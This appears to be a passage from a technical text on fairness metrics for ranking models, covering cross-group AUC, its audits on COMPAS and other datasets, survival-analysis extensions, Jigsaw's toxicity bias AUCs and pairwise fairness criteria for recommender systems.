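Even a score that gives everyone's exact risk can have very different AUCs in two groups. Suppose half of group *a* has a 10% risk of a disease and half has a 90% risk, while in group *b* half has a 40% risk and half has a 60% risk. The positives are the people who get the disease, and the base rate is 50% in both groups. In *a*, 90% of positives and 10% of negatives have the high score. A random positive outscores a random negative in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, so the AUC is 0.90, counting ties as half. The same calculation for *b* gives 0.60. No score could rank the members of *b* better with the same information, because their risks are closer together.

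The relationship has an exact form. Take two random members of a group with true risks *p* and *q*, where *p* is higher. The chance that the riskier one turns out positive and the other negative is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse is *q*(1 − *p*). The first exceeds the second by *p* − *q*. Averaging over all pairs gives

AUC = ½ + *D* / (4π(1 − π)),

where *D* is the average gap in risk between two random members and π is the group's base rate. In the example, *D* is 0.4 in *a* and 0.1 in *b*, and 4π(1 − π) is 1. With equal base rates, the group with the larger average gap in risk has the higher AUC. What counts is the spread of the true risks. The spread of the scores or of a single feature isn't enough, and *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) proves that a feature's overall variance in each group doesn't determine which group has the higher AUC.

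Medical statisticians call this the effect of case mix, the variety of patients on whom they test a model. They call the AUC, and its extension to outcomes that unfold over time, the c-statistic. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a study by Pennells and colleagues, who tested a model of coronary heart disease on several study populations. The c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. For another model, QRISK2, the c-statistic was lower in general practices with older patients and more smokers. This could be because risks varied less among patients in those practices, or because the predictors were more weakly linked to the disease there.

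These two explanations call for different responses, and the AUC alone can't distinguish them. They can also offset each other. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes simulations of a statistical test based on the change in the c-statistic between two populations. The test detected a difference when only the case mix had changed, and detected none when a wider mix of patients made up for weaker predictors. Similarly, a model can have equal AUCs across groups but work worse for a group whose risks vary more.

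One remedy is to put the group's predicted risks into the formula, which gives the AUC the group would have if every predicted risk were exactly right. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* uses a similar model-based c-statistic to estimate how much of a change in performance comes from case mix. If *b*'s observed AUC is 0.60 and its predicted risks also imply 0.60, the narrow range of risks accounts for the low figure. If they imply 0.75, something is wrong with the predictions.

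In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from AUC to other performance measures. They considered several ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics or in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. In each case, the best possible model could perform better for some groups than for others. If the model makes the best possible prediction for each group, differences in the distribution of risk scores explain the whole performance gap.

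Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the full population so that its scores, or its members' recorded characteristics, have the same distribution as a group's, and then comparing the model's performance on the group with its performance on the reweighted population. They applied this to racial and ethnic groups in American census data. For predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000, recorded characteristics explained a good part of the performance differences between groups. For predictions of who had public health insurance, they generally didn't, and including race and ethnicity in the model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

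A gap that disappears after reweighting may still be worth fixing. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that fits the data badly can also pass this comparison. Missing information causes a similar problem. Suppose that *b*'s patients have risks of 10% and 90%, just like *a*'s, but their clinic never orders the blood test that distinguishes them. The best available score is then 50% for all of them, and their AUC is 0.50. After reweighting by score, the whole gap would appear to come from *b*'s narrow range of scores, even though ordering the test would close it.

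## Ranking accuracy between groups

Kallus and Zhou built their criterion from the cross-group pairs that within-group AUCs leave out. They begin with a curve, the cross-ROC curve or xROC, which plots the true positive rate of one group against the false positive rate of the other as a single threshold moves over both groups' scores. The area under it is the cross-group AUC, with half credit for ties:

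xAUC(*a*, *b*) = P(S₊(*a*) > S₋(*b*)) + ½ P(S₊(*a*) = S₋(*b*)),

where the letter in brackets after each S shows which group the random positive or negative comes from.

Lowering the threshold from the top score traces the curve for *a*'s repayers and *b*'s defaulters among the ten loan applicants. The defaulter at 80 gets a loan first, so the curve moves right by half. The repayer at 75 moves it up by half, the defaulter at 70 moves it right by another half, and the repayer at 50 moves it up to the top right corner. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.5, so xAUC(*a*, *b*) = 0.25. All three of *b*'s repayers outscore all three of *a*'s defaulters, so xAUC(*b*, *a*) = 1.

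The xAUC gap is xAUC(*a*, *b*) − xAUC(*b*, *a*), or −0.75 here. Which group this disadvantages depends on whether a high rank helps or harms a person. If high-ranked people receive loans or treatment, a negative gap disadvantages *a*, because its positives too often rank below *b*'s negatives. But if the positives are defendants who are rearrested, and a judge detains the highest-ranked people, the same gap disadvantages *b*, because its members who are not rearrested too often rank above members of *a* who are. Reversing the order of the scores and swapping the positive and negative labels exchanges the two xAUCs, which reverses the sign of the gap.

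The measure also applies to decisions about amounts, such as the size of a loan or the hours of support. If the amount always rises with the score, xAUC(*a*, *b*) is the chance that a positive from *a* gets more than a negative from *b*.

### The four parts of the overall AUC

Every pair of a positive and a negative falls into one of four types, depending on the group each person comes from. The overall AUC is therefore a weighted average of two within-group and two cross-group AUCs. Let *p*ₐ be the share of all positives who belong to *a* and *n*ₐ the share of all negatives who do, and define *p*_b and *n*_b in the same way. Then

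AUC = *p*ₐ*n*ₐ AUC(*a*) + *p*_b*n*_b AUC(*b*) + *p*ₐ*n*_b xAUC(*a*, *b*) + *p*_b*n*ₐ xAUC(*b*, *a*).

For the ten applicants, the weights are 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.36, and the weighted sum is 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.78, which matches the overall AUC found earlier. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives this split for two groups and notes that an overall AUC of 1 requires all four component AUCs to be 1.

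An overall figure below 1 can hide a bad part. For the applicants, the worst part, 0.25, has the smallest weight. This will happen often, because a group with a low base rate supplies few of the positives and the other group supplies few of the negatives, so there are few pairs of a positive from the first and a negative from the second. The low-base-rate group also tends to get lower scores, which makes those pairs the hardest to order correctly.

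### A head start in bell-shaped scores

Suppose that the scores of *a*'s negatives follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and those of its positives follow N(1, 1). In group *b* the negatives follow N(1, 1) and the positives N(2, 1). This is the earlier rearrest example in different units and with the groups exchanged, so both within-group AUCs are again 0.76. The formula for bell-shaped scores also works across groups, as Kallus and Zhou show:

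xAUC(*a*, *b*) = Φ((μ₊(*a*) − μ₋(*b*)) / √(σ₊(*a*)² + σ₋(*b*)²)).

Here *a*'s positives have the same score distribution as *b*'s negatives, so the score ranks them no better than chance, and xAUC(*a*, *b*) = Φ(0) = 0.50. The positives in *b* score two points higher on average than the negatives in *a*, so xAUC(*b*, *a*) = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. The gap, xAUC(*a*, *b*) − xAUC(*b*, *a*), is −0.42.

The next table varies *b*'s head start, which is 1 in this example. The last column assumes that each group supplies half the positives and half the negatives.

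| Head start of *b* | AUC within each group | xAUC(*a*, *b*) | xAUC(*b*, *a*) | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Half a standard deviation creates a gap of 0.22 but lowers the overall AUC by less than 0.01, so a developer who chooses between models by overall AUC would hardly notice.

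A gap can also arise when the two groups have the same average scores for negatives and for positives but different spreads. Suppose negatives average 0 and positives average 1 in both groups. In *a*, the standard deviation is 2 for negatives and 1 for positives, while in *b* it is 1 for negatives and 2 for positives. Both within-group AUCs are 0.67. However, xAUC(*a*, *b*) is 0.76 because it compares the two narrow distributions, *a*'s positives and *b*'s negatives, while xAUC(*b*, *a*) is 0.64 because it compares the two wide ones.

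An xAUC gap of zero also does not mean that the groups fare equally. If negatives and positives have mean scores of 0 and 1 in *a* and −0.5 and 1.5 in *b*, and every standard deviation is 1, both xAUCs are 0.86, but the within-group AUC is 0.76 in *a* and 0.92 in *b*. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) argues that equalising only the within-group AUCs, or only the cross-group ones, can leave the other kind unequal, so it proposes raising the lowest of the four instead.

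### The audits

Kallus and Zhou audited models trained on four public data sets. They split each data set at random 50 times, training on 70% of the people and testing on the other 30%. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. The other was RankBoost, which learns to put pairs in the right order. They rescaled RankBoost's output to act as a probability. The table gives the logistic regression's results, averaged over the splits.

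| Data and number of people | Positive | Groups *a* and *b* | AUC(*a*) | AUC(*b*) | xAUC(*a*, *b*) | xAUC(*b*, *a*) | xAUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,167 | does not reoffend | Black, white | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 | −0.209 |
| Adult (US census), 30,162 | earns over $50,000 | Black, white | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.944 | −0.079 |
| Framingham heart study, 4,658 | develops coronary heart disease within ten years | non-female, female | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 | +0.058 |
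| German credit, 1,000 | repays | under 25, 25 and over | 0.726 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.802 | −0.094 |

On the COMPAS data, when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the Black defendant was ranked as higher risk in about 40% of pairs. When the white defendant didn't reoffend and the Black defendant did, the white defendant was ranked as higher risk in 19% of pairs.

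The Adult data have the same pattern, with much higher accuracy. A low-earning white person outranked a high-earning Black person in 13.5% of pairs, while a low-earning Black person outranked a high-earning white person in 5.6%. The gap is small compared with the one for COMPAS, but the ratio of the two error rates is slightly larger. A lender that used such a score to find good customers would pass over well-paid Black applicants for badly paid white ones more often than the reverse.

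Framingham has the smallest gap, which exists even though the two within-group AUCs are identical. If a clinic gave preventive care to the highest scorers, women who would develop heart disease would rank below healthy men in 26% of pairs, and men who would develop it would rank below healthy women in about 20%. The German credit gap is larger, but each test set had only 300 people, and the standard errors of the two xAUCs are 0.048 and 0.031. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so those data offer little evidence of a disparity.

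RankBoost produced gaps of −0.23, −0.07, +0.06 and −0.07, in the same order as the table. Kallus and Zhou took this to suggest that the disparities don't depend on the type or complexity of the model. Two models are too few to support such a general claim, especially since both learned from the same features and labels. The results show that the gaps can persist even when an algorithm directly targets ranking accuracy.

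### What the COMPAS figures measure

Two labels in the COMPAS audit seem to be wrong. Kallus and Zhou describe the negatives as people who reoffended violently, but the size of their data set fits rearrest for any offence. ProPublica's general analysis included 6,172 defendants, while its violent one included only 4,020. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021) used a prepared version of the file with exactly 6,167 people, in which the outcome is any rearrest within two years and race has only two values.

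The group labelled Black appears to include everyone who isn't white. Kallus and Zhou report that Black non-reoffenders outrank reoffenders of either group at a rate of 0.698. This must be an average of 0.737 and 0.604, weighted by each group's share of the reoffenders, which implies that the group labelled Black makes up 71% of them. In the counts from Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of the ProPublica data, non-white defendants make up 71% of all reoffenders, whereas Black defendants make up 67% of the Black and white reoffenders. The difference is clearer among non-reoffenders, where the implied share is 62%, and the corresponding shares are 62% for non-white defendants and 54% for Black defendants. So about a fifth of the "Black" group were probably Hispanic, Asian, Native American or listed as "other".

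The disparity doesn't depend on this mistake, or on Kallus and Zhou's choice of model. It also appears in Northpointe's actual labels, whose outcomes ProPublica counted separately for Black and white defendants. Among those who didn't reoffend, 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants had the label "low risk". Among those who did, the shares were 28% and 48%. If we treat the label as a score with two values, rank "low risk" higher, and give half a point to each tie, the within-group AUC is 0.64 for both groups. The xAUC is 0.54 for Black non-reoffenders against white reoffenders and 0.74 for white non-reoffenders against Black reoffenders. The equal within-group AUCs fit Northpointe's defence, and the unequal xAUCs fit ProPublica's accusation. The gap between the xAUCs, −0.21, is almost the same as in Kallus and Zhou's audit.

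### Who bears the errors

The xAUC gap combines what happens to positives with what happens to negatives. To separate them, Kallus and Zhou define balanced versions, which compare one group's positives, or its negatives, with everyone of the opposite class:

- xAUC¹(*a*) is the chance that a random positive from *a* outscores a random negative from the whole population.
- xAUC⁰(*a*) is the chance that a random positive from the whole population outscores a random negative from *a*.

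For the ten applicants, xAUC¹ is 0.60 for *a*'s repayers and 0.90 for *b*'s. Its counterpart xAUC⁰ is 0.93 for *a*'s defaulters and 0.55 for *b*'s, so *b*'s defaulters are ranked correctly relative to repayers only slightly more often than they would be by chance.

In the COMPAS audit, xAUC¹ was 0.698 for Black non-reoffenders and 0.781 for white non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.083. Among reoffenders, xAUC⁰ was 0.766 for Black defendants and 0.641 for white defendants, a difference of 0.125. Kallus and Zhou concluded that the disparity came more from underestimating the risk of white reoffenders than from overestimating the risk of Black non-reoffenders. They interpreted the Adult results similarly, as low-earning white people being mistaken for high earners. For Framingham and German credit, they found no sign that either outcome class accounted for more of the disparity.

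The COMPAS conclusion is weaker than it looks. If each group made up half of each class, the difference among reoffenders would exceed the difference among non-reoffenders by AUC(*a*) − AUC(*b*), which is 0.036, less than twice its standard error. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount, as in the bell-curve example, produces equally large differences in both classes. There, xAUC¹ is 0.63 for *a* and 0.84 for *b*, and xAUC⁰ is 0.84 for *a* and 0.63 for *b*.

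Averages also hide how errors are spread over individuals. If xAUC(*a*, *b*) is 0.75, each of *b*'s negatives might outrank a quarter of *a*'s positives, or a quarter of *b*'s negatives might outrank all of *a*'s positives while the rest outrank none. To distinguish these cases, Kallus and Zhou calculate a conditional xAUC for each person. For a negative from *b* with score *s*, it is P(S₊(*a*) > *s*), the share of *a*'s positives who score higher. The average over all of *b*'s negatives is xAUC(*a*, *b*). Among the ten applicants, *b*'s defaulter at 80 has a conditional xAUC of 0 and the one at 70 has 0.5, for an average of 0.25.

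On the COMPAS data, Kallus and Zhou found 15 white reoffenders who ranked above nearly all the Black non-reoffenders. A test set of that size would include about 250 white reoffenders, so these 15 are a small minority. An investigator could read each of their files to find out what caused the model's errors. Errors in the other direction were less extreme.

### Patients whose outcomes take time

A hospital often needs to know which patients will fall ill sooner, but some patients leave a study before anyone finds out. Medical researchers measure ranking in such data with the concordance index, the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event earlier has the higher predicted risk. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extended xAUC to this setting. Their xCI(*a*, *b*) is the same chance when the patient with the earlier event comes from group *a*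 and the other comes from group *b*. They proved that the overall index is a weighted average of the xCI values, in which a combination (*a*, *b*) gets little weight if it has few usable pairs of patients.

One analysis tested ten-year stroke predictions for Black and white participants in three long-running American studies. A Cox model, the standard regression for such data, ordered pairs by risk correctly 72% of the time when both participants were Black and 75% when both were white. For pairs with one Black and one white participant, it was correct 83% of the time when the Black participant had the earlier stroke and 62% when the white participant did. Two other kinds of model had similar gaps, and the weakest was correct only 57% of the time when the white participant had the earlier stroke.

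As in the COMPAS audit, the stroke models tended to rank Black people higher in predicted risk. A high COMPAS score could lead to detention, but if a clinic used the stroke scores to decide who got preventive care first, the errors would disadvantage white patients. Wang and colleagues note more generally that systematically higher scores can mean harsher treatment in one setting and better access to help in another.

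Another of their examples shows where a gap can come from. Using data on 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over, they predicted deaths with a Cox model that included sex. The model correctly ordered 80% of man-woman pairs in which the man died first, but only 43% of those in which the woman did. Including sex in such a model adds a constant to the score of everyone of one sex, much like the head start in the bell-curve example. Leaving sex out changed the within-group figures by less than 0.01 but cut the cross-group gap from 0.38 to 0.01. The researchers then altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they partly revealed her sex. With the altered data, the gap was 0.31 even though the model had no variable for sex.

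Not every medical model has a large gap. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's set of risk equations, ranked men who developed any cardiovascular disease above women who did not 81.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who did not 75.5% of the time. Accuracy within each sex differed more, at 74.5% among men and 82.5% among women.

### More than two groups

With *k* groups there are *k*² within-group and cross-group AUCs, or 16 for four groups. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose one number per group instead. Their group-level AUC is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs that include at least one member of the group. They tested it on PREVENT's predictions of heart attacks, strokes and related disease in 166,088 American patients. The within-group AUCs were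 nearly equal, at 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients, but the group-level AUCs were 0.710 and 0.785.

The single number can hide the xAUC gap because it averages the two directions that the gap compares. With only two groups, both group-level AUCs include the same cross-group pairs. In the bell-curve example with groups of equal size and equal base rates, both AUCs are (0.76 + 0.50 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.73, so they don't show the xAUC gap of 0.42. The averaging may also explain why the order reversed in the PREVENT audit when the researchers calculated a second version, based on the concordance index, for the same patients. Hispanic patients then had the higher figure, 0.841 against 0.775. An auditor who wants fewer numbers but needs to know which group is disadvantaged could use the balanced xAUCs, which give two numbers per group, one for each direction.

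### Diagnosis and equal risk

Kallus and Zhou offer xAUC as a tool for finding possible problems in a model. They don't treat a gap as proof of unfairness, and they doubt that changing the scores to close it is always appropriate. Their reviewers disagreed about this caution. One complained of finishing the paper without knowing what to do with xAUC. The meta-reviewer (NeurIPS, 2019) considered the caution a strength, since Kallus and Zhou claimed only to reveal something that is hard to see with other measures. The meta-reviewer also noted that xAUC is difficult to interpret when base rates differ, and called this a potential weakness but not a fatal one.

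The measure also assumes that everyone competes under the same rule. A single threshold varies across both groups' scores, and anti-discrimination law often requires the groups to share a threshold. A cross-group gap therefore doesn't matter for the scholarship fund with separate regional lists, or for a programme with room for everyone eligible.

xAUC draws one random person from each group and class, however many people they contain. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that, when base rates differ, calling a gap unfair also assumes that these random individuals should face equal risks of misranking. Someone who cared about total errors would weight each type of pair by how common it is. In the COMPAS data, pairs of a Black non-reoffender and a white reoffender make up 18% of all pairs with opposite outcomes, and pairs of a white non-reoffender and a Black reoffender make up 27%. When these shares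 are multiplied by the error rates, misranked pairs of the first type make up 7.2% of all pairs with opposite outcomes, and misranked pairs of the second type make up 5.0%. This weighting reduces the disparity from about 2.1 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The disparity still disfavours Black defendants, although we can't tell from either ratio how much of it the difference in rearrest rates would produce by itself.

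## Pairwise criteria in content moderation and recommendation

Engineers at Google found the same kind of cross-group error in scores for online comments. Google's Jigsaw unit runs Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Moderators can review the highest-scored comments first, or a website can hide everything above a threshold. Positives are toxic comments and negatives are non-toxic ones. Comments are grouped by whom they mention, not by who wrote them. For example, comments that mention gay people form one subgroup, and all other comments form the background.

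The first version of Perspective's model gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", partly because comments with those words were so often toxic in its training data. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, but the measures that came out of work on this problem apply to any score.

### Pinned AUC

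In 2018 Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed the pinned AUC, a single number for each subgroup. It is the AUC on a test set drawn half from the subgroup and half from a random sample of all comments. If the model scores the subgroup's harmless comments too high, they outrank toxic comments from the sample and the AUC falls.

A year later, most of the same researchers withdrew their support for pinned AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that it depends on the share of each subgroup's comments that are toxic. Their test set held 77,000 artificial comments built from templates with 50 identity terms, and half the comments for each term were toxic. The researchers took the 1,514 comments containing the word "gay" and removed a random half of the non-toxic ones, which left 1,136, two thirds of them toxic. Averaged over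 100 random removals, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed.

The cause is how an overall AUC weights its four parts. In the balanced test set, each part has a weight of one quarter. After the removal, comments with "gay" make up 40% of the non-toxic comments in the mixture and 57% of the toxic ones. The part that compares non-toxic "gay" comments with toxic background comments now has a weight of 0.17, while the part that compares toxic "gay" comments with non-toxic background comments has a weight of 0.34. For the same model and test set, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.57 for the first part and 1.0 for the second. The model's worst part lost about a third of its weight, which by itself raises the average from 0.87 to about 0.90.

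Real comments are not balanced this way. Jigsaw had people label 1.8 million comments, and they labeled 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women and 28% of those that mentioned gay people. A model's pinned AUC would therefore differ between subgroups even if its four component AUCs were the same for each.

### Three AUCs for each subgroup

Borkan and colleagues replaced the pinned AUC with separate measures of its parts:

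- The subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC of the subgroup.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the chance that a random toxic comment from the background outscores a random non-toxic comment from the subgroup.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the chance that a random toxic comment from the subgroup outscores a random non-toxic comment from the background.

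The last two measures, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, are xAUC(background, subgroup) and xAUC(subgroup, background) applied to a single list of comments. A low BPSN AUC means that many thresholds will produce false positives in the subgroup, and a low BNSP AUC means that many will produce false negatives. Randomly removing half of the non-toxic comments that contain the word "gay" would leave all three measures the same, apart from sampling noise.

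For comments with "gay", the first version of the model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. The model separated toxic comments containing the word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the harmless ones outscored toxic comments without the word 43% of the time. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which is worse than random. Jigsaw then added non-toxic examples with such words to the training data. In a later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual", and it had risen from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

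### The average equality gap

The three AUCs compare toxic comments with non-toxic ones. The average equality gap, or AEG, compares comments of the same class, and it has a version for each class. For toxic comments,

positive AEG = ½ − P(S₊ > S₊(subgroup)),

with half credit for ties. The negative AEG uses the scores of non-toxic comments instead. Both range from −½ to ½, and a value above zero means that the subgroup tends to score higher than the background. (Another formula in the paper, written as an area between curves, has the opposite sign, but the published results follow this one.)

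The positive AEG is also the average difference between the subgroup's true positive rate and the background's (subgroup minus background), with a threshold set at the score of each toxic background comment in turn. If equal opportunity holds at every threshold, the positive AEG is therefore zero. The reverse isn't true, because differences at strict and lenient thresholds can cancel. Borkan and colleagues prove only that, when the AEG is zero and scores vary continuously, the two rates are equal at some threshold between the extremes.

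They also say an AEG of zero means that the two distributions have the same average, which isn't quite right. If every toxic background comment scores 0.5, while half the subgroup's toxic comments score 0.4 and the other half score 0.9, the AEG is zero but the averages are 0.5 and 0.65.

The AEG shows that the toxicity model was only partly repaired. For harmless comments containing "gay", the negative AEG was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the later one. The later version lowered these comments' scores enough to rank them below most toxic comments, but it still ranked them above harmless background comments about 97% of the time.

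### Which changes each measure detects

Borkan and colleagues simulated several ways in which a subgroup's scores can differ from the background's:

| Subgroup's scores relative to the background's | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
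| Positives lower, negatives higher | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Same averages, wider spread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Same averages, spread wide enough to overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

A large upward shift lowers the BPSN AUC, and a large downward shift lowers the BNSP AUC. When a model separates the subgroup's toxic and non-toxic comments badly, the subgroup AUC falls most. A small shift clearly changes only the AEGs, and it may be harmless because one threshold can still separate toxic from non-toxic comments almost perfectly in both groups. Borkan and colleagues therefore treat a difference in the AUCs as a likely problem and a difference in the AEGs as a possible one.

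None of the measures detects a wider spread of scores when the averages are equal, but the spread can still matter at a threshold. Suppose toxic comments average 0.8 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the background and 0.05 in the subgroup, and all non-toxic comments score around 0.3. All three AUCs are 1 and both AEGs are zero. Yet a website that hides everything above 0.75 misses 16% of the toxic comments in the subgroup and less than 1% of those in the background. A lower threshold would catch nearly all of them in both groups, so the disparity comes from a badly chosen threshold, and an audit that ignores thresholds can't detect the disparity.

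Raters also marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 real comments. The AUCs on these comments were lower than on the artificial ones and varied more between identities. Harmless comments about Black, gay and Jewish people had the strongest tendency to score as toxic, and those about men, Christians and Asian people had the weakest. The later version of the model improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra training data. Its results across comments of all lengths changed little.

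Ranking models requires a single score, but these metrics give five numbers for every identity. When Jigsaw ran a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, which drew more than 3,000 teams, it combined the overall AUC with a generalised mean of each of the three bias AUCs across identities, according to slides published by Data Council. The score left out the AEGs. Organisers can set a generalised mean to give the lowest values the most weight, so that good results for most identities don't hide a bad result for one.

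### Comparing items for the same query

A toxicity model scores all comments on one scale, but a recommendation system ranks items separately for each query, which in this field means a user together with circumstances such as the time and the device. An item with a 60% predicted chance of a click may be the best available for one user and the worst for another. Testing whether the system ranks items correctly therefore requires comparing only pairs that compete for the same query.

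Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, developed criteria of this kind for a live recommender system. They wanted to find out whether it ranked some groups of items too low, as when a social network shows posts from one demographic group less prominently than users' interest in them would justify. In each pair, the positive is the item the user clicks and the negative is a relevant item the user doesn't click. Beutel and colleagues define three criteria for two groups:

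- Pairwise fairness requires that a clicked item be equally likely to outrank an unclicked one, whichever group the clicked item belongs to.
- Intra-group pairwise fairness requires the same when both items come from one group.
- Inter-group pairwise fairness requires the same when the items come from different groups. A clicked item from *a* must outrank an unclicked item from *b* as often as a clicked item from *b* outranks an unclicked item from *a*.

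Their example has three items from group A and three from group B. In the first list the user clicks A1, and in the second the user clicks B1:

- A2, A3, B1, **A1**, B2, B3
- A1, A2, A3, **B1**, B2, B3

The clicked item, A1 in the first list and B1 in the second, outranks two of the other five items, so pairwise accuracy is 2/5 in both lists. But A1 outranks two of the three items from B, while B1 outranks none of the three from A. In the second list, every item from B ranks below every item from A, even though the user clicked one from B. Intra-group accuracy is higher for B, because B1 outranks both other items from B and A1 outranks neither of the other items from A.

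The clicked item is fourth in both lists. In a list of *n* items with one click, the clicked item's position is 1 plus (*n* − 1) times the share of the other items that outrank it, so here it is 1 + 5 × 3/5 = 4. Overall pairwise fairness therefore gives clicked items the same average position in both groups if the lists are equally long. It doesn't show which group's items rank above the clicked ones.

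Clicks alone can mislead, because a sensational title attracts clicks from people who leave at once. Beutel and colleagues therefore compare accuracy between groups only among clicked items that led to the same level of engagement afterwards, such as time spent, a purchase or a rating. Suppose a system ranks the clicked item correctly in 90% of pairs when the user stays and in 60% when the user leaves quickly. If users stay after 80% of clicks on A's items and 20% of clicks on B's, the overall accuracies are 0.84 and 0.66. But the two groups have the same accuracy at each level of engagement, so the system meets the criterion. The criterion is reasonable if engagement measures an item's value to the user. If users leave B's items for some other reason, such as slow loading, the comparison hides part of B's disadvantage.

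### Random pairs

Historical clicks are a poor guide to what users prefer. Users are more likely to click an item if it is near the top, and the records contain no clicks on items that the old system never showed. To avoid both problems, Beutel and colleagues ran an experiment on a small share of queries. For each query, they drew two items at random from those that an earlier stage of the system had retrieved as relevant. They showed the two in the second and third positions in random order, so that each was equally likely to get the advantage of the higher position. Whenever a user clicked one of the two, they recorded the pair, the click and the engagement that followed.

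The experiment tests only the ranking stage. If the retrieval stage seldom selects a group's items, few of them enter the random pairs, and those few could still be ranked perfectly. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes retrieval is fair in some sense, which they leave undefined.

Sampling makes the pairwise measure practical for the company that runs the system. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, point out that it requires groups and relevance only for the sampled items, whereas the original forms of criteria based on exposure (the attention each position attracts) require data on the complete ranking. The pairwise measure is harder to use for an outsider who sees only the top of each list. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, couldn't calculate pairwise measures for a set of academic search engines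 because they had neither full rankings nor scores. They did have the models for book recommendations, so they compared each book a reader had rated with 10,000 that the reader hadn't. This method treats every unrated book as a negative, including those the reader would have liked but had never seen.

### A penalty on unequal margins

Beutel and colleagues used half of their random pairs to correct the ranking model and the other half to test it. The model was a neural network that predicted clicks and engagement for one item at a time. To its usual training loss they added a regulariser, a penalty that discourages an unwanted pattern:

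loss + |Corr(*M*, *G*)|.

For each random pair with one item from each group, *M* is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score, and *G* is 1 if the clicked item belongs to the subgroup of interest and −1 otherwise. If *M* tends to be lower when the clicked item is from the subgroup, *M* and *G* are correlated and the penalty grows. The researchers balanced the pairs so that the clicked item came from each group about half the time.

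As Beutel and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty doesn't guarantee inter-group fairness, because it equalises average margins rather than the share of correctly ordered pairs. For example, margins of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 average zero, as do margins of 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, but three of the four pairs are correctly ordered in the first set and only one in the second.

In practice it worked well for pairs with one item from each group. The subgroup made up about 0.2% of all items. The company didn't publish the accuracies themselves, only the percentage by which accuracy for other items exceeded accuracy for the subgroup:

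| Pairs compared | Advantage of other items, original model | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Both items from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| One item from each group | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The original model's overall gap was smaller than either of its parts, so an audit that measured only overall pairwise fairness would have missed most of the problem. This can happen when items outside the subgroup supply nearly all the competitors. The overall comparison is then mostly between pairs of non-subgroup items and mixed pairs in which the user clicked a subgroup item. Suppose the accuracies for these two kinds of pair are 0.65 and 0.60, an advantage of 8%. If accuracy is 0.81 for mixed pairs in which the user clicked a non-subgroup item and 0.57 for pairs within the subgroup, the gaps are 35% for mixed pairs and 14% for same-group pairs, close to the published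 ones.

The remaining same-group gap is less troubling because it arises from the similarity of items in the small subgroup, which makes them harder to order. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference.

Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy for items outside the subgroup in mixed pairs. That accuracy fell to about the level of same-group pairs, which suggests that the original model had gained accuracy by favouring whichever item wasn't in the subgroup. Total engagement didn't change in most live tests, but this is a weak test of the downsides, since a change affecting 0.2% of items would hardly affect the total.

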